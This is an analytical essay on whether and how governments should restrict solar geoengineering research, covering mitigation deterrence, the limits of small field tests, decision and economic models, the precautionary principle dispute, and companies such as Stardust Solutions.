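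*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) describes a group game in which one player acted as a policymaker and the others as citizens, who could pay to prevent a simulated climate disaster. The citizens kept contributing when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers expected them to stop, so they avoided geoengineering even when using it would have left everyone better off.

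These results are good evidence against the simple claim that people who hear about a technical fix stop caring about emissions. But the experiments measure individuals' reactions, mostly soon after they read a short text. Attitudes might change after years of hearing that a deployment was being prepared. The experiments also cannot show how governments or fossil-fuel companies would behave. A finance minister who wants to delay an expensive policy has different motives from someone deciding whether to donate a few dollars. An oil company could use solar geoengineering as an argument against regulation without believing in it. Deterrence could even be unintentional, if governments set lower carbon prices because economic models included future cooling.

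The limited evidence about companies is mildly reassuring. SRM360 found no sign that fossil-fuel interests were funding work on solar geoengineering, though some organisations did not disclose all their funding. The field also takes very little money away from other climate work. It received about $44 million a year in 2021–2025, while philanthropists alone gave around $15 billion to cutting emissions in 2024. If research does deter emissions cuts, it will probably do so through expectations and political arguments, which grant records would not show.

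Research might even reduce deterrence by showing how limited the technology is. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker call it "the best defense against moral hazard" in the title of an article discussed in Conversable Economist's *Is Geoengineering Research Objectionable* (2021). That is plausible if the findings are discouraging and widely reported, but encouraging findings could increase deterrence.

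### Which routes each rule would block

A deployment moratorium would block the final step of every route from research to deployment for as long as it held. It would have the least effect on technical capability, because engineers could keep improving equipment in the meantime. A government that later abandoned the moratorium could then deploy sooner than if the research had never happened. Only a limit on research and development would slow the growth of that capability.

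The non-use letter's funding commitment covers only public money, though, and governments account for only about a third of the funds already committed from 2026 onwards. Almost all of that third is British. If public agencies withdrew, the constituency for research would shrink, but governments would have less control over it because a larger share of the remaining experts would depend on private donors and investors.

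The two rules differ less on normalisation than they first appear to. A firm moratorium on deployment gives forecasters and finance ministries a reason not to plan on solar geoengineering, although regular reviews leave open the possibility of its use. A research limit would reduce the supply of optimistic simulations. Neither would stop economists from assuming in their projections that solar geoengineering will cool the planet. The letter's commitment to oppose solar geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies addresses normalisation more directly than its restrictions on experiments do, and governments could combine such a commitment with continued research.

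Mitigation deterrence is the hardest to block, because anyone can already cite the cooling after Mount Pinatubo's eruption and a low cost estimate without a new study. A moratorium on deployment would make geoengineering a less certain fallback, and so a poorer excuse for delaying emissions cuts. Limiting research would prevent some encouraging headlines, but it would also prevent findings that might discredit exaggerated promises.

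The strongest argument for limiting research is therefore that research builds the capability to deploy, and its strength depends on how likely a later government is to break a moratorium on deployment. Governments could address the influence of researchers and funders by instead letting research continue under a body that can end it. To meet McKinnon's standard, that body would have to watch for signs of lock-in and be able to withdraw funding or ethical approval quickly.

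## What research can find out and when it is worth having

Limiting research would slow progress toward being able to deploy solar geoengineering, but governments would also give up whatever the research would have found. How much they would lose depends on the question being studied. Scientists can reduce some uncertainties with computer models and others by releasing a kilogram of particles. Some effects would appear only after decades of global use, and other unknowns are political.

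### What models and small tests can narrow

Climate models let scientists compare many ways of cooling the planet without releasing anything. They can vary the latitude and height of the injections, estimate how a given layer of particles would shift rainfall, and simulate a sudden stop. Some of the most useful results are discouraging. For example, one early proposal was to test the method over the Arctic and keep the effects there, but simulations and records of past eruptions suggested that the cooling would reach as far south as 30°N and weaken the summer monsoons in Africa and Asia.

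But models simplify the atmosphere by dividing it into boxes that are often a hundred kilometres or more across, so they have to represent droplets and clouds with approximate formulas. If a formula is wrong, running the model more times will not correct it. Talati warns that relying too heavily on models may give people "false confidence" about how solar geoengineering would unfold.

Scientists can check models against eruptions and ship tracks. But *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs* explains that an eruption is an imperfect substitute for a deployment, because it is a single burst and because volcanic ash complicates the measurements. Reproducing the aftermath of Pinatubo is a real test of a model, but it doesn't show that the model can predict the effects of a sustained deployment.

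Small field tests can improve some of the formulas. In the stratosphere, researchers could watch droplets form and collide in the first minutes and hours after a release, and measure the chemical reactions that affect ozone. Over the ocean, they could find out whether sprayed salt particles reach the base of the clouds, and how the clouds respond. Wood and Ackerman, who reviewed a set of proposed cloud experiments, argue that the experiments would also help scientists understand how aerosols in general affect the climate, so the results would be useful even if nobody ever deployed cloud brightening.

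A small stratospheric test releases particles into clean air, but in a real deployment, aircraft would inject sulphur into air that already held droplets from earlier flights. Much of the new sulphur would make those droplets bigger and so less effective. A one-tonne release therefore cannot show how many million tonnes a year it would take to cool the planet by one degree.

### What only sustained use would reveal

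In 2010, the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that, because of this problem and the natural variability of the weather, stratospheric geoengineering "cannot be tested without full-scale implementation". Two volcanic eruptions illustrate how this variability can hide an effect. Kasatochi released about 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 2008, and Sarychev released about 2 million in 2009. Each released more than a thousand times as much as the 500-tonne regional test discussed earlier would, yet scientists could not detect an effect on the climate.

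Robock and his colleagues concluded that a useful test would need large injections for about a decade. They warned that injecting 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year could reduce summer rainfall in Africa and Asia, which might affect more than two billion people there. Even if harvests failed, it would be hard to prove that the test was the cause.

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, calculated how large and how long a test would have to be. They treated the problem as one of hearing a signal over noise. The signal is the change in temperature or rainfall that the test causes, and the noise is the variation that would have happened anyway. The typical error in measuring the response, as a fraction of the response itself, is:

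error = 1 ÷ (s × u × √N)

Here u is the forcing in the test in watts per square metre, N is the test's length in years, and s is the signal-to-noise ratio for a test of one watt per square metre lasting one year. Because of the square root, a test with half the forcing has to run four times as long to be equally accurate.

To estimate s, they ran a British climate model for 500 simulated years at a time, raising and lowering the sunlight in cycles of 2 to 64 years. The table shows their values of s for a four-year cycle and the test lengths the formula gives for a forcing of 1 watt per square metre. The errors are standard deviations, so the true error has roughly a one-in-three chance of being larger.

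| What scientists want to measure | s | Years for a 25% error | Years for a 50% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average temperature | 0.83 | 23 | 6 |
| Average rainfall over land | 0.66 | 37 | 9 |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 147 | 37 |
| Rainfall in India | 0.27 | 219 | 55 |

By the Pinatubo scaling used earlier, a forcing of 1 watt per square metre would take about 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Even a rough measurement of the effect on the Indian monsoon would require injecting that amount every year for half a century.

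The same formula gives large errors for the ten-year climate response test that Keith and colleagues described in 2014, which would produce 0.5 watts per square metre. The error would be about 76 per cent for global temperature and more than twice the size of the effect for Indian rainfall, so the test could not reliably show whether the monsoon had become wetter or drier.

Scientists could rule out some extreme outcomes sooner. MacMynowski and colleagues found that a decade of testing at 0.4 watts per square metre would show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the temperature response to a full-sized deployment would not exceed the estimate by more than 1.5°C. Detecting that the planet has cooled is much easier than measuring by how much. In a doctoral thesis, Lo used a climate model and found that the global cooling from 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would be detectable within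 ten years. But most governments would care more about their own territory. In the 2011 simulations, it took more than 50 years to detect a local change in temperature in most parts of the world, and longer still to detect one in rainfall.

Even a perfectly measured short test could mislead. Land cools faster than the ocean, and the contrast between them drives the monsoon. When the forcing changes every year or two, the oceans have little time to respond, so rainfall changes a lot for each degree of global cooling. In the model, India's rainfall changed up to seven times as much per degree in a two-year cycle as under a slow, sustained change. A short test, like an eruption, could therefore make the threat to the monsoon look worse than it is. A short test would also miss slow changes in ocean circulation, which could cause the opposite mistake.

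These numbers come from one fairly old model, in which the researchers simulated a dimmer sun instead of particles. They describe their test lengths as upper limits, because statistical methods that look for a predicted pattern across many regions could shorten the tests. Better methods might save years or even decades, but they seem unlikely to shorten a fifty-year test of the monsoon enough for governments to call it small.

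How operators ran the test would also matter. MacMynowski and colleagues would switch the forcing on and off, because a weak, steady forcing is hard to tell from gradual warming. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021), in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, studied what a planner would learn from ordinary deployment and found that a small or medium-sized deployment would slow learning. Scientists work out how the climate behaves partly by watching it warm, and a modest deployment would reduce that warming, making it harder to distinguish from random weather. Only an unrealistically large deployment would speed up learning. The model does not cover laboratory work or local field tests, so it is not an argument against those.

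Robock's group and MacMynowski's disagree less than they seem to. Robock's group says that a test requires full-scale use, while MacMynowski's says that a smaller one could teach something but accepts that any test large enough to detect globally could accurately be called "sub-scale deployment". A moratorium on deployment would therefore rule out such a test, as would the non-use agreement. Governments that choose the moratorium over the agreement would gain knowledge from publicly funded models and small field tests, but they would still have to decide whether to lift the moratorium without having measured the regional effects.

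### What no experiment would settle

Some of the largest unknowns are about how people would behave. Nobody knows whether one country would deploy against the wishes of others, whether governments would cut emissions less, or whether operators would stop if the results were bad. CEEW, an Indian research institute, points to the fear of "free drivers", countries that act alone because the technology is cheap. It adds that the value of solar geoengineering depends critically on how it affects emission cuts.

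Social scientists can study these questions through history, interviews and role-play, without spraying anything. But their answers will stay uncertain because they depend on what future governments decide. A perfect forecast of the monsoon might even make the politics harder, by showing each country exactly what it stood to gain or lose.

### An illustrative decision model

Whether research is worth having depends on what people would do with the results. A simple formula makes this easier to see:

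Net value of research = pB(g₁ − u) − (1 − p)H(h₁ − u) − M

- p is the chance that using solar geoengineering would be beneficial overall.
- B is the benefit if it is, and H is the harm if it is not.
- u is the chance that someone uses it without the research.
- g₁ is the chance of use after research if it would be beneficial.
- h₁ is the chance of use after research if it would be harmful.
- M is the loss from weaker emission cuts.

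The first part of the formula is the gain if research makes good use more likely. The second is the loss if it makes bad use more likely, or the gain if it makes bad use less likely.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the formula works. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that using solar geoengineering would bring a benefit of 100, and a 70 per cent chance that it would cause harm of 200. Without research, the chance of use is 10 per cent. Research raises that chance to 40 per cent if use would be beneficial. It also weakens emission cuts, which causes harm of 5.

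If research reveals the danger and people respond to it, the chance of harmful use might fall from 10 to 5 per cent:

0.3 × 100 × (0.4 − 0.1) − 0.7 × 200 × (0.05 − 0.1) − 5 = 9 + 7 − 5 = +11

If research instead creates equipment and a lobby that override the bad results, the chance of harmful use might rise to 20 per cent:

0.3 × 100 × (0.4 − 0.1) − 0.7 × 200 × (0.2 − 0.1) − 5 = 9 − 14 − 5 = −10

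The two cases involve the same science and differ only in the response to bad news. With these numbers, research stops being worthwhile once h₁ passes about 13 per cent. The next table shows the results under a few other assumptions.

| Assumptions | h₁ | M | u | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People respond to bad results | 0.05 | 5 | 0.1 | +11 |
| People respond, but emission cuts weaken much more | 0.05 | 16 | 0.1 | 0 |
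| Bad results are overridden | 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Bad results are overridden, but emission cuts are unaffected | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −5 |
| Use is just as likely without research | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | +1 |

Much of the dispute over research is about h₁ and M. Someone who expects lock-in and mitigation deterrence will assign high values to both and oppose research, even if they agree with its supporters about every property of the particles. There is little evidence for either value. Experiments on individuals suggest that M is small, but they are weak evidence of how governments would respond. SCoPEx ended because of public opposition, not bad results.

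The last row shows why people who expect a reckless deployment anyway often support research. If a government or company might go ahead without knowing the effects, research can do less to make matters worse, and it could help prevent a mistake.

A moratorium that holds would lower h₁, because the ban would stay in place after bad results. If h₁ fell to zero and nothing else changed, the value of research in this example would rise to +18. This overstates the value, because a moratorium strong enough to prevent harmful use after research would probably also prevent use without research. With u also at zero, the value is +7, and it falls to zero if h₁ reaches 5 per cent. If nobody could ever lift the moratorium, good results would not lead to use either, and research would be worth −5 unless it had other purposes, such as detecting someone else's deployment. Research is therefore most useful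 under a moratorium that stays in force after bad results but that governments can lift after good ones.

The formula treats use as either good or bad for the world as a whole, although a real deployment could help one region and harm another. It also assumes that people can put a number on p and H. Zeckhauser and Wagner (2019), in *Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, distinguish risk, where all the probabilities are known, from uncertainty and from ignorance. People cannot include a side effect in H if nobody has thought of it. Research may uncover such effects, but the formula gives no way to estimate in advance how many there are.

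### Why published models disagree

Economists have modeled the same choice in more detail and reached very different conclusions, mostly because they assume different things about how later decision-makers would behave.

Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, imagine two generations. The present one decides how much to cut emissions and whether to pay for developing solar geoengineering. The next one learns how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide and then decides how much geoengineering to deploy. It may take the side effects less seriously than the present generation does, perhaps because of an emergency, lobbying or familiarity with the technology.

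If the two generations agree about the side effects and development is cheap enough, it makes sense to develop the technology as a backup. As the later generation's bias towards using it grows, the present generation becomes less willing to pay for development, and a research ban can become rational. For some parameter values, an extreme bias makes a ban rational even if the research is free.

Without any bias, having the technology leads the present generation to cut emissions less, which Goeschl and colleagues regard as a sensible adjustment. But if the present generation expects a strong bias and develops the technology anyway, it cuts emissions more than it would without the bias, so that its successors have less reason to overuse the technology. In some cases it cuts more than it would if the technology did not exist. This result assumes that the present generation cares about its descendants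 and plans carefully for their mistakes. Most governments have not handled climate change that way so far.

Research in that model can only make the technology available, not reveal that it is dangerous. Quaas, Quaas and colleagues (2017), in *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?*, allow for both outcomes. In their model, a first generation decides whether to do research, a second decides how much to cut emissions, and a third decides whether to deploy. Johannes Quaas, a meteorologist, later co-chaired the European evidence review.

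In a model with three generations, early research into solar geoengineering makes deployment more likely. If the second generation learns that the technology is safe, it cuts emissions less, so severe climate change becomes more likely and the third generation has more reason to deploy. Research is still the rational choice for the first generation unless two conditions both hold. The first generation must care more about the third, relative to the second, than the second generation itself does, and the second generation's emission cuts must respond too weakly to news that the technology is harmful. The first generation might then forgo research so that its successors, not knowing whether the technology is safe, cut emissions.

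This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks a slippery slope is enough to justify a ban, because use can become more likely for good reasons. But Quaas and colleagues assume that nobody deploys the technology once research has shown it to be harmful (h₁ is zero in the illustration), and that all generations have the same preferences about deployment. Critics of research worry about the cases these assumptions exclude.

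*The value of information about solar geoengineering and the two-sided cost of bias* (Harding, Belaia and Keith, 2022) adds solar geoengineering to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the world economy. It estimates that cutting uncertainty about how well the technology works by a third by 2030 would be worth about 4.5 trillion US dollars, while a research programme would cost about 2 billion. Most of the gain comes from less climate damage rather than lower spending on emission cuts. David Keith also co-wrote the 2011 calculation.

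The model has a single planner who acts for the whole world and considers five possibilities for how well solar geoengineering works. In the worst of them, the technology can still cut global climate damage by 45 per cent. Side effects such as ozone loss cost only 0.1 per cent of the world's economic output for each watt per square metre. The planner therefore never faces a technology that does more harm than good at any scale of use. In the illustration, this would be close to setting p at 1, which removes harmful use from the formula.

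Harding and colleagues also examine excessive optimism. They estimate that a planner who believed the technology worked perfectly, and learned the truth only in 2050, would lose the world up to $1.9 trillion. A moratorium on deployment until 2050 would cost about $10 trillion, because the planet would be hotter in the meantime. This seemingly strong argument against a moratorium assumes that the planner is ready and able to deploy well before 2050, and that perfect information arrives in that year and immediately ends both the bias and the moratorium. People who worry about lock-in expect the bias to continue after the evidence arrives.

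They acknowledge that the result may not hold in a world of many governments. Better information could encourage one country to deploy alone, and the resulting conflict might do more harm than the cooling did good. The $10 trillion figure leaves out that possibility, so governments should not use it on its own to judge a moratorium whose main purpose is to prevent such a deployment.

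## The dispute over the precautionary principle

Economic models of solar geoengineering need probabilities and estimates of harm that nobody can supply with much confidence. Both sides of the research dispute rely on the precautionary principle, environmental law's rule for decisions under that kind of uncertainty. The non-use campaign thinks the principle requires governments to stop developing the technology. The European Commission's advisers and UNEP think it rules out deployment but allows supervised research.

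### What the principle requires

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992 and the European Group on Ethics quotes in its opinion. Under this principle, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

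The precautionary principle is easy to apply to a factory that wants to discharge a new chemical into a clean river. The river is safe as it is and only the chemical might do damage, so the regulator can restrict the chemical without waiting for proof of harm.

Principle 15 can be used to argue both for restricting solar geoengineering and for researching it. Geoengineering threatens serious damage, so governments may restrict it before anyone has proved the harm. But warming also threatens serious damage, and someone could describe geoengineering research as a cost-effective measure against it. Principle 15 does not establish which danger should come first. Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, note the irony that scientists first proposed geoengineering as a precaution, to have ready in case of a climate catastrophe.

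### The case for non-use

In November 2026, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and an international group of legal, social and natural scientists set out the case for non-use in the journal *Earth System Governance*. The University of Amsterdam summarised the article in *Precaution Means Non-Use*. The argument has four steps:

1. Precaution ordinarily restrains an activity that may cause serious harm until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable.
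2. Solar geoengineering may cause such harm, for example by shifting rainfall or by making later generations dependent on it.
3. Any programme large enough to provide the evidence would impose the very risks it was meant to assess.
4. Governments should therefore allow no development, no outdoor experiments and no deployment, while leaving atmospheric and climate research unrestricted.

The claim about evidence is largely right, since even a ten-year test with large injections could not reliably measure the effect on the Indian monsoon. But regulators often accept a risk without knowing every effect, and how much risk is acceptable depends partly on the alternative.

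The campaign's argument is weaker when it moves from opposing deployment to opposing development. Testing a nozzle in a laboratory does not shift rainfall. The campaign could argue that developing a technology is pointless if no evidence could ever justify using it, but some of the same work would help governments recognise or respond to another country's deployment. Or it could argue that development is dangerous because it makes deployment more likely.

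The campaign's reply to UNEP's working paper, published earlier in 2026 and also called *Precaution Means Non-Use*, relies mainly on the danger that research will lead to deployment. It cites UNEP's own warning that research momentum and funding can narrow future choices, and describes further experiments as "learning by doing" towards possible deployment. The legal argument therefore holds only if research does create this lock-in, and the evidence for that is mixed.

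Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues also attribute the demand for more research to four misconceptions, which they find in a decade of prominent assessments and again in UNEP's 2026 paper:

- More research can solve problems that are not really gaps in knowledge.
- The precautionary principle permits experiments instead of constraining them.
- People who call for restrictions are silencing debate.
- Taking part in the governance of research is a substitute for the power to decide.

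The criticism of the first belief is fair for political questions but less convincing for uneven regional effects, which models can help to estimate. Calling the second belief a misconception does not advance the argument, because whether precaution permits experiments is the point in dispute.

The campaign has good reason to resent being accused of silencing debate. According to its reply, UNEP's paper contrasted people who want stronger governance with those who "wish to silence discourse". Arguing for a ban is an ordinary part of political debate, and some governments have considered the matter and reached the same view. African environment ministers have called for a non-use mechanism, and Mexico has announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments.

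### The argument from overshoot

Wewerinke-Singh thinks the most serious argument for solar geoengineering is that the world may need it to limit the harm from exceeding 1.5°C of warming. The draft of the main decision at the UN climate conference in Antalya acknowledged that peak warming would probably pass 1.5°C within a few years, but the conference ended in November 2026 without agreement on that decision.

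Wewerinke-Singh replies that solar geoengineering would mask warming, make it easier to continue the emissions that cause it and add new risks. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues also object on legal grounds. The International Court of Justice has confirmed that 1.5°C is the primary temperature goal under the Paris Agreement, and the parties have adopted the IPCC's view that limiting warming to 1.5°C means pathways with little or no overshoot. A large overshoot is therefore a failure to meet the goal, and they think that solar geoengineering, as a second intervention in the climate, would make the failure worse.

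This is a good reason not to let governments count artificial cooling as compliance with the Paris Agreement. But it gives little guidance to a government that has to act after the world has missed the goal. That government has to choose between a hotter planet and a hotter planet with some of the heat masked, and it can't tell from the definition of the goal which is more dangerous.

### What three international courts have said

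In support, the campaign cites three recent advisory opinions, in which international courts explain the law without deciding a case between two parties. All three are about states' duties on climate change, not solar geoengineering. The descriptions below are based on the campaign's reply to UNEP.

In 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea closely linked precaution to due diligence, the care that governments must take to protect the marine environment. Governments breach this duty if they fail to take adequate account of risks of serious harm. This would clearly matter for a large programme of spraying seawater into clouds. But a government that assessed a small spraying test, limited its size and monitored the results could argue that it had met the duty, so the ruling is more useful against careless research than against supervised research.

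In July 2025, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the precautionary approach is a guiding principle of the law on climate change. It also found that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is part of customary law, which binds all states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. A deployment that weakened another region's monsoon could breach this duty, but releasing a kilogram of particles from a balloon would not, because it would not cause significant harm.

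The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went furthest in its opinion OC-32/25. It reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters, so that those who create a risk must justify it. It also recognised a prohibition on massive and irreversible environmental harm as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement. The campaign calls the reversed burden "decisive" and argues that anyone who wants to develop solar geoengineering must first show that it is safe and governable.

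The court interprets human rights law for the Americas, so governments in Europe do not have to follow its opinion. It is also unclear what developers would have to prove, because the opinion is about climate change in general and does not specify whether the burden of proof applies to the proposed activity or to the whole technology. If it applies to the activity, a team planning a one-kilogram release has to show only that the release is safe, and could probably do so. If it applies to the whole technology, no team could ever meet it.

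Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Governance*, question the common claim that international law contains little that applies to the technology, and examine the many kinds of impact it could have. The three opinions support their argument on deployment, which would now be harder to defend in court. The opinions provide much less support for banning small experiments, and even less for refusing to fund a computer model.

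### The case for supervised research

Supporters of research begin with the dangers of doing nothing. Their argument, which no single body states in full, goes roughly as follows:

1. Precaution applies to the dangers of inaction as well as action.
2. Warming is dangerous, emission cuts may come too slowly, and another country might deploy solar geoengineering anyway.
3. Governments that know little about the technology would be more likely to respond badly.
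4. Small, supervised studies reduce that ignorance at little physical risk.
5. Governments may therefore allow such studies, while forbidding deployment because its risks remain too uncertain.

The Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors reject deployment partly on precautionary grounds, but according to SRM360 they also recognise that solar geoengineering might bring valuable benefits if warming exceeds temperature targets. UNEP has stressed different parts of the argument at different times. In its 2023 review, it warned that some scientists and companies were moving faster towards deployment without fully understanding the implications, contrary to the principle. The campaign quotes UNEP's 2026 paper as saying that "precaution does not mean paralysis". The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends applying the precautionary principle alongside a scientific forum and a global review, and evidently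 sees no conflict between them.

The ethics group explains the idea most fully, tracing it to the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who in 1979 urged caution towards technologies that could endanger humanity's future. The group separates a flexible "precautionary approach" from the legal principle, because people interpret the principle so differently that they rarely agree on what it requires in practice. Since waiting for complete evidence can also be risky, the group wants a balance between controlling new technologies and letting scientists collect evidence, including evidence on whether to maintain a moratorium and how to detect unauthorised deployment.

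The group also rejects the usual method of choosing the action with the best expected outcome, because nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the effects of solar geoengineering. It prefers plans that can be adjusted as governments learn more, and it wants governments to state openly which values guide their choices.

But the group concedes a great deal to the campaign by writing that indirect evidence "is all we have and will ever have access to". If that is true, research cannot produce the proof of safety the group would require before suspending its moratorium. The group can still defend research for other purposes, such as detecting deployment, but it would have difficulty defending research as a route to safe use.

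The campaign objects to any weighing of the risks of geoengineering against the risks of warming. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, treat geoengineering as a problem of multiple risks because it would not simply reverse climate change and could have side effects that differ by method. The campaign replies that governments should not use one speculative risk to justify taking another, and that the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions.

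However, the same reply describes applying the principle as a scientific assessment followed by a decision that weighs the costs and benefits of "action and inaction". A decision that weighs inaction can't easily leave out the possibility that emission cuts will be too slow. The campaign could consistently answer that it has considered this danger and finds geoengineering worse, but people who agree on what precaution means could still disagree about which risk is greater.

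### Did the European experts misapply precaution?

Davies and Vinders think the Commission's experts considered only half of the problem. EU treaties make the precautionary principle binding on the Union's environmental policy, and in EU law it mainly requires officials to survey the available science as fully as possible before deciding which risks to accept. Davies and Vinders argue that the survey must cover the risks of researching and not researching, and of deploying and not deploying.

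By that standard, Davies and Vinders find both expert reports one-sided, because the Advisors and the ethics group examined the dangers of solar geoengineering but not the danger of being unprepared if emission cuts failed. Davies and Vinders think the Advisors confused how safe an outcome would be with how likely it is to be achieved. A world with very low emissions would be safer, but aiming only for that world is not a safe plan if governments may not get there.

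This criticism is sound but somewhat overstated. The Advisors acknowledged possible benefits in an overshoot, and the ethics group discussed what should guide a decision if large-scale deployment became the only way left to limit climate change. They mentioned the danger but assessed it less carefully than the technology. Both authors have some connection to the research side. The EU's Co-CREATE project on responsible research and the Centre for Future Generations funded the article, and Vinders works for one of Co-CREATE's partners.

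Davies and Vinders' analysis also gives some support to opponents of research. It accepts that political dangers such as lock-in, weaker emission cuts and international conflict can count under the precautionary principle, although courts have so far applied it only to direct physical harm. Opponents would need a plausible, reasoned account of how the harm could come about, and Davies and Vinders think opponents have one.

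Restrictions must also be proportionate, meaning no stricter than necessary. Davies and Vinders compare solar geoengineering with a new treatment for lung cancer. People might fear it would discourage smokers from quitting, but governments usually respond with prevention campaigns and let the research continue. For solar geoengineering, Davies and Vinders suggest keeping emission targets legally separate, informing the public about the technology's limits and negotiating rules for its governance. The EU would have to investigate whether such measures could work before it stopped research altogether.

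The comparison with cancer treatment is imperfect because a patient can refuse treatment, and a hospital can stop offering it, without affecting the rest of the world. If research led to planetary deployment, nobody could opt out, and stopping suddenly could be dangerous. The proposed safeguards would therefore have to be more reliable than a campaign against smoking.

Davies and Vinders write that in practice the principle "justifies caution but rarely compels it". They object most firmly to permanent bans. EU courts require governments to revisit precautionary decisions when the science or the circumstances change, so Davies and Vinders consider a permanent ban on research or deployment both irrational and unlawful. The non-use letter has no review clause, and the EU would probably need to add one before joining. A temporary refusal to fund research could still be lawful if officials had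 considered the risks on both sides.

### The right to science

A ban on experiments also has to be compatible with the freedom of research. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, requires its members to respect the freedom that scientific research needs and to take steps to develop science and spread its results. According to the ethics group, a UN committee interprets this freedom to include choosing a project's aims and methods, questioning its ethics, and withdrawing from it on grounds of conscience.

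However, the committee recognises limits, and the ethics group concludes that scientific freedom is compatible with regulating solar geoengineering. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues go further and argue that the right to science supports non-use. The campaign replies that legitimate research deserves protection, but nobody should use the label to legitimise "speculative and risky endeavours".

The strength of the objection depends on the restriction. Refusing a grant does not violate a scientist's freedom, since no one has a right to public money for a particular project. Johannes Quaas told Science|Business that scientists are in favour of "knowing more", which is a reason to fund research but does not oblige governments to do so. A ban on outdoor experiments does limit scientists' choice of methods. Governments could easily justify banning a test that affects a million square kilometres,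 but would find it harder to justify banning one that uses a few grams of salt. A treaty that also banned private laboratory work would need the strongest justification.

In principle, scientists also have the right to publish their results. The committee says any restriction, including one in a contract, should be reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest. The ethics group regards free access to findings as a "paramount ethical obligation" in this field because the technology could affect the whole planet. A company that kept its particle design secret would have trouble meeting that standard, even if no agreement restricted its research.

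### Consent to an experiment and to a planetary programme

The campaign's point about participation and power is clearest in the case of Indigenous peoples. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets out the principle of free, prior and informed consent. People must be able to decide without pressure, before a project begins and with adequate information, and they must be able to refuse. The campaign points out in its reply that a consultation that cannot change the decision does not meet this standard.

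A community can give such consent to a local experiment. The people near the site are identifiable, and researchers can describe what they will release and cancel the experiment if the community refuses. The Saami Council's objection to Harvard's planned balloon flight shows why researchers should ask early. Consent is less straightforward for a release in the stratosphere, because winds would carry the particles over many countries. But if the amount is too small to affect anyone, it would be reasonable to ask only the communities near the launch site.

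A planetary programme could not obtain consent in the same sense. It would affect billions of people, some of whom would certainly refuse, and later generations would have to maintain it. At most, governments could make a collective decision through representatives, which some people would have to accept against their will. People exposed to warming have not consented to that either, but this does not entitle a few governments to impose another danger on them.

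The campaign is therefore right that consent to one project cannot authorise a global programme. But that alone does not make an experiment wrong if the local community agrees to it. Residents of an Australian town can consent to a seawater spray in their bay, though not to cloud brightening on behalf of Indian farmers. The farmers would have a claim to be asked about the experiment only if it raised the chance of a deployment that affected them.

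### The premise in dispute

Both sides oppose deployment today, and both accept that small tests cannot reveal the effects of decades of use. They disagree about this premise: *governments that allow the development of solar geoengineering will still be able and willing to prevent its use if nobody has shown that its risks are acceptable.*

If the premise is true, the campaign's argument justifies banning deployment and very large tests, but not a harmless experiment. If it is false, an experiment that does no damage itself can still help bring about a deployment that nobody has shown to be safe, and supporters of research would have to weigh that danger against the value of what scientists might learn.

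The premise is a prediction about how institutions will behave, so the law cannot show whether it is true, but the law can affect who has to provide the evidence. If the reversed burden applied to the technology as a whole, researchers would have to show that governments could stop them. Under Davies and Vinders's interpretation of EU law, opponents would have to give plausible reasons to think that governments could not, and officials would have to consider whether a milder restriction would be enough.

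## Private companies and states outside the rules

A promise not to use solar geoengineering binds only the governments that make it, so states that refuse to join can carry on as before. Companies have to obey only if the country they work in turns the promise into law. Stardust Solutions and Make Sunsets, the two best-known companies in the field, show how much a research ban and a deployment-only ban would each fail to cover.

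### What the two companies do

Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust in March 2023. The company is based near Tel Aviv and registered in Delaware. Two of the founders used to work for the Israeli government as nuclear physicists, but Stardust says it has no affiliation with that government. It has raised $75 million, $60 million of it in a single round in October 2025 (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Stardust wants to sell to governments, and has hired a Washington lobbying firm as it seeks regulation and possible US government contracts.

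*Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Stardust says its technology will be ready by the end of the decade, but that it will not deploy it until governments authorise this. In April 2026 the company published its own safety guidelines and guiding principles. Specialists interviewed for SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* were unimpressed. Shuchi Talati said that nobody could independently verify the principles, and that a company cannot claim to be transparent while keeping its particle secret. Janos Pasztor, whose 2024 governance report Stardust endorsed, wanted to know how the company was putting its principles into practice.

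Stardust answered part of this criticism in May. E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* described the particles as spheres of amorphous silica half a micron across, which aircraft would release about 11 miles up. The company also published results on one of the main engineering problems, the clumping of fine powder. Segev, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient dispersal of submicron solid particles for stratospheric aerosol injection*, blew silica out with compressed gas and found that a water-repellent coating kept 50–85 per cent of the mass below one micron, compared with 10 per cent for untreated particles. Stardust made this progress on a delivery system without deploying anything.

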